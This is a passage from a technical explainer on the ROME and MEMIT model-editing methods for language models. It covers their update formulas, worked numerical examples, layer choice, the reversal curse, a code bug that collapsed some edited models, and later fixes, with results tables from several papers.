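In the example, (1, 0) has a share of 0.2 and (0, 1) a share of 0.8. The edit shifts the matrix's output in the same direction for every input, towards whatever makes the model produce "Paris", but by different amounts. For a good edit, the share should be close to 1 for the Space Needle in any context and close to 0 for Pike Place Market. Limiting the edit to one subject depends entirely on different subjects having sufficiently different keys, because ROME has no separate mechanism for it.

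The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ also leaves a trace of the subject in the edited weights. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses this trace to try to recover what somebody edited. For a single ROME edit, the attack reduces to scoring each candidate subject by the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between its key and the edited subject's key. This matters if an edit was meant to hide something.

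### Which layer and token to edit

ROME computes the key at the subject's last token and inserts the pair into a middle layer, but the algebra works for any token and any W. Meng and colleagues therefore varied both to check their causal tracing results. Edits to GPT-2 XL worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers. At earlier or later tokens, generalisation, specificity or both were poor.

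The share formula suggests why. "Space" also begins "Space Shuttle" and "Space Invaders", so its key presumably contains too little information about this building. The key of a later word such as "of" reflects the wording of the prompt as well as the subject. At the last token of the name, the model has enough context to identify the building but has not yet processed the relation.

For comparison, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the attention weights in layer 33, where attention had its strongest traces. Given the original prompt, both edits could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But with the prompt "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the output described it as a symbol of France after the attention edit and as the symbol of Rome after the ROME edit. This fits the idea that middle MLP layers recall facts and later attention reads them out. The two edits differ in method as well as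 location, though, so the comparison isn't a clean test of that idea.

More recent results on GPT-J show that the depth of a ROME edit affects how well it carries over to paraphrases. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied ROME at four depths to 100 CounterFact records.

| Layer | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
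|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 92.5% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 73.0% | 65.6% |

Efficacy barely falls, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can succeed at almost any layer of GPT-J. Generalisation drops by more than a quarter. The decline was far steeper on rephrased questions that the model had to answer in its own words, from 92.5% at layer 5 to 31.7% at layer 20 in one of the two settings. He and colleagues suspect that the subject's keys in two different wordings become less similar in deeper layers. A paraphrase such as "Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle?" puts new words before the subject. If those words influence the key more at layer 20 than at layer 5, an edit at layer 20 has less effect on the paraphrase.

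They also tried writing the same fact into several layers at once. Six copies, each computed as if it were the only one, raised accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6% but cut specificity from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the generated text became far more repetitive. He et al. attribute the damage to an edit signal that overwhelms other information in the hidden state. This is roughly what one would expect, since each of the six updates makes the full change needed to produce the new object.

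ROME also works outside transformers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied it to Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent model with neither attention nor MLP layers. They edited each of the three weight matrices in a Mamba block, at every layer, using 2,000 CounterFact facts. Edits to all three matrices worked over a range of early and middle layers. The output matrix, which adds its result to the running sum much as W does, worked best, although its generalisation fell after about layer 43. This was not obvious from Mamba's causal traces, because the block's output has strong effects at the end of the prompt as well as at the subject. Sharma and colleagues speculate that reading text from beginning to end is enough to concentrate recall at the end of a subject's name, whatever the architecture.

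### Why an edit works in one direction

A ROME edit does not carry over to the reversed statement, for two reasons that follow from the formula. Suppose an edit changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", and someone then asks the model for the capital of England. The key for "England" overlaps little with the key for "Paris", so the edit has little effect. A larger effect would not help, because the update makes the model more likely to output "England", while the correct answer after the edit is "Paris".

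Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark for such cases and tested nine editors, including ROME, on five models. They kept a case only if the unedited model could already answer the reversed question for the original fact, such as giving London as the capital of England, so ignorance of the relation can't explain a failure. Even AlphaEdit, a newer locate-and-edit method, recalled 98.45% of edits forwards but only 0.88% in reverse on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. Most editors did not even make the desired reverse answer more probable, as one would expect if the reversed question hardly activates the edit.

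ROME's algebra can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary training has a similar weakness. A model fine-tuned on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) states that all editing algorithms suffer from it, too. The degree varies a lot, though. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the same LLaMA-3 got 51.78% of reversed questions right with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone.

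Diffusion language models help separate the two causes because they are not tied to left-to-right order, so a reversed sentence is not inherently harder for them. Yet *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that an update fitted to one key can still fail to activate from the reverse query, and proposes installing keys from both sides of the statement. The equivalent in ROME is a second edit with England as the subject and Paris as the object.

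### Single edits that wrecked a model

For a small number of facts, a single edit with ROME's original code badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied CounterFact edits one at a time, each to a fresh model, and measured the edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and they counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Out of 21,919 edits, 77 caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b.

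A ROME edit that looks harmless can ruin the model. One such edit changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM. In the worst GPT-J case, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61.4% to zero. Fewer than one edit in 250 did this, so the damage barely changes average scores. The usual checks on individual edits can also miss it, because one of the ruined GPT-2 XL models had a perfect locality score.

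Two teams independently traced the problem to the code. According to Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, the program did not compute the update in the ROME paper but this one:

W′ = W + (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀)

Here k is the averaged key from step one, and k₀ is the key from the prompt without a prefix. The averaged key appears in the row vector (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, in both the numerator and the denominator, while k₀ appears in the residual and as the last factor of the denominator.

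When the update uses only one kind of key, the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, a form of squared length, so it is always positive. Using two kinds makes the denominator an inner product between different vectors, which can be close to zero.

Take the worked example again, with the averaged key still (1, 1), and suppose the bare key is k₀ = (1, −0.2). The denominator is now

0.25 × 1 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.05

The residual is (1, 3) − (1, −0.2) = (0, 3.2), so Λ = (0, 64), and the second row of the update is (16, 64) instead of (0.4, 1.6), which is 40 times as large. The new matrix still maps k₀ to exactly (1, 3), because the small denominator cancels for that one key. But for the common key (1, 0), the second output is 16 where it used to be 0, and for the averaged key it is 81 where it should be 3. This may help explain why the error went unnoticed for so long, since a test on the bare prompt uses the one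 input for which the faulty formula gives the right value.

Real models show the same pattern. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the denominator for GPT-2 XL averaged 0.04 in the collapse cases and 9.60 in normal ones, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

Mixing the keys was harmless for most facts because the two keys are usually similar. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the exceptions have a one-token subject at the start of the prompt, like "Minecraft". The first token has nothing before it to attend to, and its keys are unlike any others. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, they lie at an average distance of 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. Any prefix moves the subject out of first position, and its key then looks normal, so the bare and averaged keys of such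 a subject are far apart.

Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, which don't collapse after these edits because their tokenisers place a special token before the text. When the team removed that token, these models collapsed too. Llama2's own 21 failures differ in that their subjects end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and nobody has explained them in detail.

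The correction is to use one kind of key throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli call the version with averaged keys r-ROME, and this is the R-ROME that Datta and colleagues used in their search for golden layers. Gupta and colleagues also tried p-ROME, which uses only bare keys. The table gives their results for 5,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

| Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall score |
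|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 99.92% | 96.29% | 75.8% | 89.32 |
| r-ROME | 99.74% | 99.09% | 80.62% | 92.22 |
| p-ROME | 99.9% | 97.04% | 80.0% | 91.42 |

The main reason to use r-ROME is that it eliminates the enormous updates. Its average score on GPT-2 XL was slightly lower than the original ROME's, at 89.18 against 89.35. Yang and colleagues made the same correction under the name C-ROME. On the facts whose edits had destroyed GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after an edit fell from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69.

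But C-ROME still failed on most of the facts that had caused collapse, with an efficacy of only 5.19% on GPT-2 XL and 30.59% on GPT-J. The update now fits the averaged key, but the test prompt still begins with the subject and produces the unusual first-token key, so the edit barely affects it. When Yang and colleagues added a random prefix to the test prompt, efficacy rose to 100% on both models, but generalisation was still only 16.88% on GPT-2 XL and 32.94% on GPT-J.

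Fitting the bare key instead, as p-ROME does, would probably cause a different problem for these subjects. First-token keys in GPT-2 XL are so close together that an edit to "Minecraft" at the start of a sentence might well affect many other words in the same position.

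## MEMIT: writing thousands of facts across several layers

ROME's formula takes one key and one value, so writing a thousand facts means applying it a thousand times. When Meng and colleagues applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, results held up for about ten edits but were degrading by 32. MEMIT instead computes one update for the whole list of facts and spreads it across several layers.

### The batch update

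Consider a single layer first. Let the columns of K₀ and V₀ be the old keys and values, and let the columns of K and V be the keys and values of the new facts. A direct extension of ROME would require W′K = V exactly. With thousands of facts, according to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, such hard constraints would probably conflict or severely damage the model. MEMIT therefore puts the old and new pairs into one sum of squared errors:

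minimise ‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W′K − V‖²

This is ordinary least squares over a longer list of pairs, and the normal equation for that list is

W′(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ

Writing W′ = W + Δ and multiplying out gives

WK₀K₀ᵀ + WKKᵀ + Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ

The old matrix satisfies WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ, so these two terms cancel:

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = (V − WK)Kᵀ

Let R stand for the residuals V − WK, one column per fact, and C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ. The update is then

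Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

As in ROME, the old values no longer appear in the formula for Δ. Unlike a ROME edit, Δ can have a rank as high as the number of facts, up to the 4,096 rows of W in GPT-J, so a large MEMIT edit is not a low-rank change.

Meng and colleagues again estimate the average of kkᵀ from a text sample, but now multiply it by a constant:

C₀ = λ · E[kkᵀ]

If K₀ had n columns, K₀K₀ᵀ would be n times the average of kkᵀ over those columns, so λ can be read as the number of old memories to weigh against the new facts. A constant factor in C cancels in ROME, but it matters in MEMIT because KKᵀ doesn't scale with C₀.

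Meng and colleagues used a λ of 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They chose these values by tuning, not by estimating how many facts a layer holds. As λ increased, specificity and the fluency of generated text steadily improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell. The combined score peaked when λ was roughly 10,000.

### ROME's constraint and MEMIT's compromise

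The two-entry example from ROME's derivation also works for MEMIT. W is the identity matrix, and

C₀ = diag(4, 1), k = (1, 1), v = (1, 3)

The residual is (0, 2), and ROME's update closed it completely. For MEMIT, the matrix C₀ + kkᵀ has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). Its determinant is 9, and its inverse has rows (2/9, −1/9) and (−1/9, 5/9). Multiplying the row kᵀ by this inverse gives

kᵀ(C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/9, 4/9)

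The column (0, 2) times this row is an update with rows (0, 0) and (2/9, 8/9). For k, the second output is now

1 + 2/9 + 8/9 = 19/9 ≈ 2.11

MEMIT moves the output from 1 towards 3 but stops a little over halfway, because going further would add more squared error on the old keys than it removes on the new one. The squared error is 0.99 over the five old keys used to compute C₀ and 0.79 on the new key, for a total of 1.78. ROME reaches 3 exactly, but its squared error on the old keys is 3.2.

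For a single fact the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. Let s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, which is 1.25 here. Then

ROME: Δ = R(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / s

MEMIT: Δ = R(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + s)

So MEMIT covers a fraction s/(1 + s) of the distance, here 5/9. Dividing C₀ by ten multiplies s by ten and brings that fraction closer to 1. As C₀ shrinks towards zero, MEMIT's answer approaches ROME's.

| Old-memory term | Second output for k | Disturbance of the five old keys |
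|---|---|---|
| 10 × C₀ | 1.22 | 0.04 |
| C₀ | 2.11 | 0.99 |
| C₀ / 10 | 2.85 | 2.74 |
| C₀ / 100 | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| ROME, any scale | 3 | 3.2 |

The fraction also depends on the key. If a subject's key points in directions that are rare in ordinary text, s is large and MEMIT writes a fraction close to 1. The fraction is smaller when the key points in common directions.

### Working up through the layers

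MEMIT applies this formula at several layers in turn. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, which Meng and colleagues chose by causal tracing.

1. For each fact, MEMIT searches for a target hidden state z at the last edited layer L, which is layer 8 in GPT-J. Gradient descent adjusts a vector δ, added to the hidden state at the subject's last token, to make the new object as probable as possible after the prompt. As in ROME, the loss is an average over random prefixes. On GPT-J the search takes 25 steps, and δ may not exceed three-quarters of the length of the original hidden state. The target is z = h(L) + δ.
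2. At the lowest edited layer, MEMIT runs the model and records the key for every subject, again averaged over prefixes.
3. It measures how far each hidden state at layer L still is from its target, divides that gap by the number of layers not yet edited, and uses the result as the fact's residual. The batch formula then gives Δ, which MEMIT adds to this layer's W.
4. It moves up one layer, runs the model again with the changed weights, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has edited layer L.

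ROME looks for the output of one MLP layer. MEMIT's target is instead the running sum at layer L, to which every edited layer contributes. The searches for different facts don't depend on each other, so they could run in parallel. At layer l, the residual for one fact is

r(l) = (z − h(L)) / (L − l + 1)

For GPT-J the fractions are 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, each applied to the gap that remains at that layer. If every layer closes its full share, the six contributions are equal. Layer 3 closes one-sixth of the original gap, and layer 4 closes a fifth of the remaining five-sixths, which is again one-sixth of the original. By layer 8 one-sixth is left, and that layer's update targets all of it. If a layer closes less than its share, the shortfall stays in the gap and is spread across the layers above it.

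The method depends on recomputing h(L) after every layer. *MetaKE* states this explicitly, but some later papers give the formula with one shared numerator for all layers. If that version were taken literally, the changes requested across GPT-J's six layers would add up to 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.45 times the necessary change. The damage from writing six full copies of a ROME edit shows why overshooting like this would be a bad idea.

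Meng and colleagues spread the change across several layers, citing an earlier finding that edited models are more robust when their weights change less. Splitting a change into six equal parts reduces its total squared size to one-sixth. In their tests, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity. Gupta and colleagues found that the benefit depends on batch size. Editing a single layer with MEMIT worked for batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2-7b. With larger batches, editing several layers helped the two GPT models but not Llama-2.

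MEMIT changes each layer less than ROME does, but it produces basically the same kind of edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME amplifies the signal at its single layer 35-fold in GPT-2 XL, while MEMIT's contributions at layers 13 to 17 are only modestly larger than normal. With both methods, attention in later layers then spikes well above its usual level.

Looking at the layers separately is also not enough to understand a MEMIT edit. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) measured one side effect of repeated MEMIT edits with a dispersion ratio, where a value near 1 means no effect. The full update to five layers lowered the ratio to 0.62. Each layer's share of the update, applied alone to the original model, left it between 0.97 and 1.03.

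Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, question the use of causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, because it considers only the old answer. They compared how highly LLaMA-7B's intermediate states rank the old and new answers on 10,000 prompts. The old answer rose relative to the new one in low layers at the subject's last token, and again in fairly high layers at the end of the prompt. Their editor, JEEP, applies MEMIT's formula in both regions.

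### Preservation, memorisation and EMMET

ROME and MEMIT look like different algorithms, but Gupta and colleagues derive both from one objective with two parts. Preservation keeps the outputs for old keys close to what they were, and memorisation makes the new keys return the new values. ROME treats memorisation as a constraint, W′k = v, while MEMIT treats it as a second error term:

minimise λ‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖W′K − V‖²

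In this account, spreading a change over several layers is a separate procedure that works with either ROME's or MEMIT's objective. Earlier comparisons tested ROME on one layer and MEMIT on several, so they confounded the effect of the objective with the effect of spreading the change.

Gupta and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to each write 1,000 CounterFact facts, one at a time, into the same single layer. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two methods' scores for efficacy, generalisation and specificity each differed by no more than 0.2 points. On Llama-2-7b, MEMIT generalised less well (91.7% against 96.7%) but was more specific (82.8% against 80.8%), as one would expect from an update that does not fully reach its target. Meng and colleagues had suggested that ROME generalises better when there are few edits because of its exact constraint. These results support that explanation only for Llama-2.

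If ROME can be relaxed into MEMIT, it should also be possible to extend ROME's exact constraint to a batch. Gupta and colleagues did so and called the result EMMET. Lagrange multipliers, one vector for each fact, give

Δ = R(KᵀC₀⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC₀⁻¹

When there is only one fact, KᵀC₀⁻¹K is the number s and the formula reduces to ROME's. It becomes a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a thousand facts, and is invertible only if no key is a linear combination of the others. In practice the matrix was invertible, but computing the inverse was numerically unstable, so Gupta and colleagues added 0.1 to each diagonal entry.

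EMMET performed almost identically to MEMIT on all three models, in batches of up to 10,000 facts. Both methods also did similar damage to performance on four general language tasks, although Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact memorisation would do less harm to a model's other abilities. They suggest that exact memorisation helps little because the key is only an average over different contexts.

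The algebra offers a simpler explanation. MEMIT's update has an equivalent form:

Δ = R(KᵀC₀⁻¹K + I)⁻¹KᵀC₀⁻¹

This is EMMET's formula with 1 added to each diagonal entry. Stabilised EMMET adds 0.1 instead, which gives exactly the MEMIT update for C₀/10. It is therefore MEMIT with a tenth of the weight on old memories, and it no longer satisfies EMMET's constraint exactly. In the worked example, it moves the second output to 2.85 instead of 3.

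This also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that both methods reached the same peak score, but EMMET needed a larger λ to do so. Changing λ wouldn't affect a truly exact method, because the factor cancels as it does in ROME. The close match between the two methods is therefore weak evidence about whether exact constraints help or hurt in large batches.

### Facts that share a subject

When two facts have the same key but different values, no weight matrix can store both exactly. MEMIT's formula still returns a weight update in this case, but the update is often not useful.

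Meng and colleagues exclude lists that give two objects for the same subject and relation, such as two sports for Michael Jordan, but they allow several relations for one subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) gives the example of "John Smith now plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England". Both sentences open with the name, so they have the same key at the name's last token. But the search finds one value that leads to "basketball" and another that leads to "England".

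No matrix can return two outputs for one input. For two values v₁ and v₂ under the same key, the error terms add up to

‖W′k − v₁‖² + ‖W′k − v₂‖² = 2‖W′k − (v₁ + v₂)/2‖² + ½‖v₁ − v₂‖²

The last term doesn't depend on W′, so MEMIT fits the average of the two values. With ten facts about John Smith, each contributes only a tenth of the change that would have produced its object.

To measure the effect, Dong and colleagues took 100 facts with different relations from Wikidata and made two versions of the list, one using the name John Smith throughout and the other using 100 different names. MEMIT's efficacy hardly changed as the batch grew when the names were different, but with the shared name it dropped sharply at a batch of two and was below 50% at ten. Fine-tuning did about equally well on both lists, so the facts themselves were not harder to learn.

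Keys that are similar but not identical also reduce efficacy. The template "The name of the {relation} of {subject} is" puts the relation before the subject, so the keys for John Smith differ a little from one fact to the next. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average distance between these keys was 10.5, compared with 0 for the original template and about 26 for different names. Efficacy fell as the keys got closer together.

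Their repair, MEMIT-Merge, runs one search per subject instead of one per fact. It looks for a single value that makes all the new objects likely, each after its own prompt:

v = argmin Σ −log P_v[ oⱼ | s, rⱼ ]

This can work because one value may encode several properties of a subject, and later attention may then select the one relevant to the prompt. The rest of MEMIT stays the same. The table gives efficacy for batches of 100 facts.

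| Model | MEMIT, different names | MEMIT, one name | MEMIT-Merge, one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |

The MEMIT-Merge abstract reports a success rate above 90% where MEMIT's is around 50%, which must refer to much smaller batches. A hundred new facts about one person is an extreme case, and there is evidently a limit to how many facts one vector can hold. Paraphrase scores were even lower, at 32% for MEMIT-Merge on GPT-J.

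CounterFact barely tests this weakness, because it averages 1.1 records per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a test set with 4.9 facts per subject and compared six editors on three models. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and Knowledge Neurons were hardly affected, though they were weaker editors to begin with. In GPT-J, the keys of two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first of the two edits succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. This happened whether the edits were made in a batch or one after the other.

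### Errors from spreading the residual

MEMIT's equal shares rely on a change made at layer 3 reaching layer 8 intact. The running sum carries part of the change there unaltered, but the change also alters the input of every layer in between, which shifts their outputs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, argue that this makes the shares inaccurate. They replaced one layer's output at a time with the value that MEMIT assigns to it, and measured how much the new object's probability rose. The rise was close to 1 at the last edited layer, but below 0.1 at the first in Llama 3, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. When they used values computed by a separate search at each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

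The comparison is rather unfair to MEMIT, which isn't designed for a single layer's share of the edit to produce the new object alone. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' theoretical result, an upper bound on the error in the weights that grows with the distance from layer L and with the number of facts. The bound measures error against an update that would complete the whole edit at one layer, so part of it grows only because MEMIT assigns a smaller share of the edit to layers further from L. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a growing upper bound doesn't necessarily mean a growing error.

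Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured each layer's contribution more directly in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*. They used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. The intended change at layer 4 and the resulting change at layer 8 had a cosine similarity of only 0.34. For the intended change at layer 7, the similarity was 0.72. The table shows the length of the remaining gap after each layer, as a fraction of the original gap.

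| Method | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, fully delivered | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Whole gap requested at every layer | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Layer 8 only | – | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| Forward replay | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

MEMIT's first two layers together closed only 9% of the gap, and layer 8 closed more than the first three combined. Layer 8 still delivered only about half of the change assigned to it. Its change arrives intact, so the shortfall comes from the trade-off with preserving old memories, as in the worked example. Setting every layer to close the whole gap ended closer to the target, but the change at layer 4 overshot and widened the gap. MEMIT still got closer than an edit to layer 8 alone, so spreading the change across layers helps,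 though the layers don't contribute the equal shares MEMIT was designed for.

Researchers have tried several ways to fix this. PMET divides the remaining change by the square root of the number of layers left, rather than by the number itself, which raises the first layer's share from 17% to 41% when six layers are edited. Li and colleagues propose BLUE, which edits only the first and last layers of the range and runs a separate search for each. They had found that when every layer gets its own search, the later layers soon have almost nothing left to change. In GPT-J, the search took an average of 10.5 steps at layer 3, 1.7 at layer 4 and almost none after that.

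BLUE has mixed results when edits are made in a single large batch. With 10,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, it raised MEMIT's generalisation from 87.1% to 97.4% but lowered specificity from 74.1% to 64.9%. The harmonic mean of the three scores fell from 85.4 to 84.0. On Llama 3, the mean rose from 83.2 to 90.0 because generalisation rose by almost 20 points and specificity fell by only 5. BLUE helped more when Li and colleagues applied many smaller batches in sequence.

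Liu and colleagues object that two separate searches may find incompatible targets, since many different vectors can produce the same answer. Their method, forward replay, instead searches for a target at the first edited layer, runs the model forward, and uses the resulting hidden states as targets for the later layers. This makes the targets consistent with each other, and the extra forward pass through four layers adds almost no compute.

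The next table gives results for the batch of 2,000 facts in Llama 3. Specificity here is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's top answer stayed the same.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 only | 76.2% | 48.3% | 80.5% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| BLUE | 98.4% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| Forward replay | 99.9% | 93.0% | 82.7% |

On GPT-J, however, where plain MEMIT already did well, BLUE beat forward replay, producing the exact new object for 69.2% of paraphrases compared with 65.7%. Forward replay also distributes the edit unevenly across layers, with the first layer alone closing 63% of the gap. Liu and colleagues consider this concentration in early layers a remaining limitation, but suspect that it helps specificity.

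## Reliability and generalisation in the original experiments

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME and MEMIT in 2022, on models that are small and old by current standards. They tested ROME one fact at a time on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEMIT with up to 10,000 facts at once on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

### ROME on single facts

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning, both of which change W in a single layer. Plain fine-tuning follows the gradient until the new answer is nearly certain. Constrained fine-tuning does the same but keeps every weight within a tiny distance of its old value. The other main baselines were two hypernetwork editors, MEND and the older KE (Knowledge Editor) by De Cao and colleagues. Both were already trained on general text, and Meng and colleagues also trained a version of each on 10,000 records from the training split of each benchmark.

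The first test used 10,000 zsRE records and GPT-2 XL.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.3% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 92.3% | 47.2% | 23.4% |
| KE | 65.5% | 61.4% | 24.9% |
| KE, trained on zsRE | 92.4% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| MEND | 75.9% | 65.3% | 24.1% |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4% | 99.3% | 24.1% |
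| ROME | 99.8% | 88.1% | 24.2% |

ROME had the highest efficacy, but the two hypernetworks trained on zsRE did better on paraphrases. Their training included thousands of similar questions, while ROME needs no training examples. Without training on zsRE, both hypernetworks did much worse than ROME.

The differences between the editors were far clearer on CounterFact. The next table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, and its last column is the harmonic mean of the other three.

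| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

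On GPT-J, the team used 2,000 records and fewer baselines.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 91.5 |

Plain fine-tuning also overwrites facts about neighbouring subjects. On GPT-J it left only 10.3% of them intact, so an edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris would usually have moved Pike Place Market there too. Constrained fine-tuning preserves those facts but fails on about half of the paraphrases of the edited fact. MEND has both problems to a lesser degree, and Knowledge Neurons rarely writes the new fact at all.

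ROME was the only editor that did well on all three measures, though it still lowered specificity by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J. The pattern also held in smaller models, where ROME scored 87.4 on GPT-2 Medium and 88.2 on GPT-2 Large.

The team tuned the fine-tuning baselines by searching for the best layer on 50 records. ROME still had an advantage, because its key and value came from prompts with random prefixes, while fine-tuning used only the bare prompt. This can't account for much of the gap, since ROME without prefixes still scored 86.1 on GPT-2 XL, about 19 points above the best baseline.

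The pass rates don't show how strongly an edited model favours the new object over the old one, which varies widely between methods. Meng and colleagues also recorded the new object's average lead in probability. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's lead was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. MEND's lead was 70.9 points on the edited prompt but only 12.2 on paraphrases, even though it passed 65.4% of the paraphrase tests.

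### Generated text and human ratings

Meng and colleagues also had the edited models generate text freely. After a ROME edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. After the same edit with MEND, it placed Curie in medicine for some prompts and in physics for others. The unedited model wrongly called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer. It still did so after the ROME edit, as it should after a specific edit, but described Millikan as a medical scientist after the KE and MEND edits.

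Some ROME edits carried over to related facts. After an edit placed New York's Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL described Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings, and GPT-J described Edinburgh's castle and a golf course. Other edits worked only partly. After an edit to make the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote in one sample that Knox's parents came from Frankfurt but that Knox was born and raised in Hanover.

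Fluency and consistency are automatic measures of the text an edited model generates. Fluency is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which falls when a text repeats itself. Consistency is the similarity between the text's vocabulary and that of Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new object is true. On GPT-2 XL, ROME and constrained fine-tuning were almost equal in fluency (621.9 and 621.4, against 626.6 before editing), but ROME scored higher in consistency (41.9 against 37.4). Plain fine-tuning on GPT-J cut fluency to 387.8, and some of the output was only the word "Frankfurt" repeated.

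Fifteen unpaid volunteers then judged texts about 50 false facts. For each fact, they ranked passages from three models (GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, GPT-2 XL after constrained fine-tuning, and the original) by consistency with the new fact and by fluency, giving 150 rankings on each criterion. When the two edited models were compared, the volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent, but 1.3 times as likely to rate the fine-tuned model's text as more fluent.

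The consistency result is better supported than the fluency result. Over 150 rankings, the consistency ratio of 1.8 to 1 means a split of roughly 96 to 54, which would be very unlikely by chance. The fluency ratio of 1.3 to 1 means a split of about 85 to 65, which chance could plausibly produce. If the loss of fluency is real, the entropy measure did not detect it.

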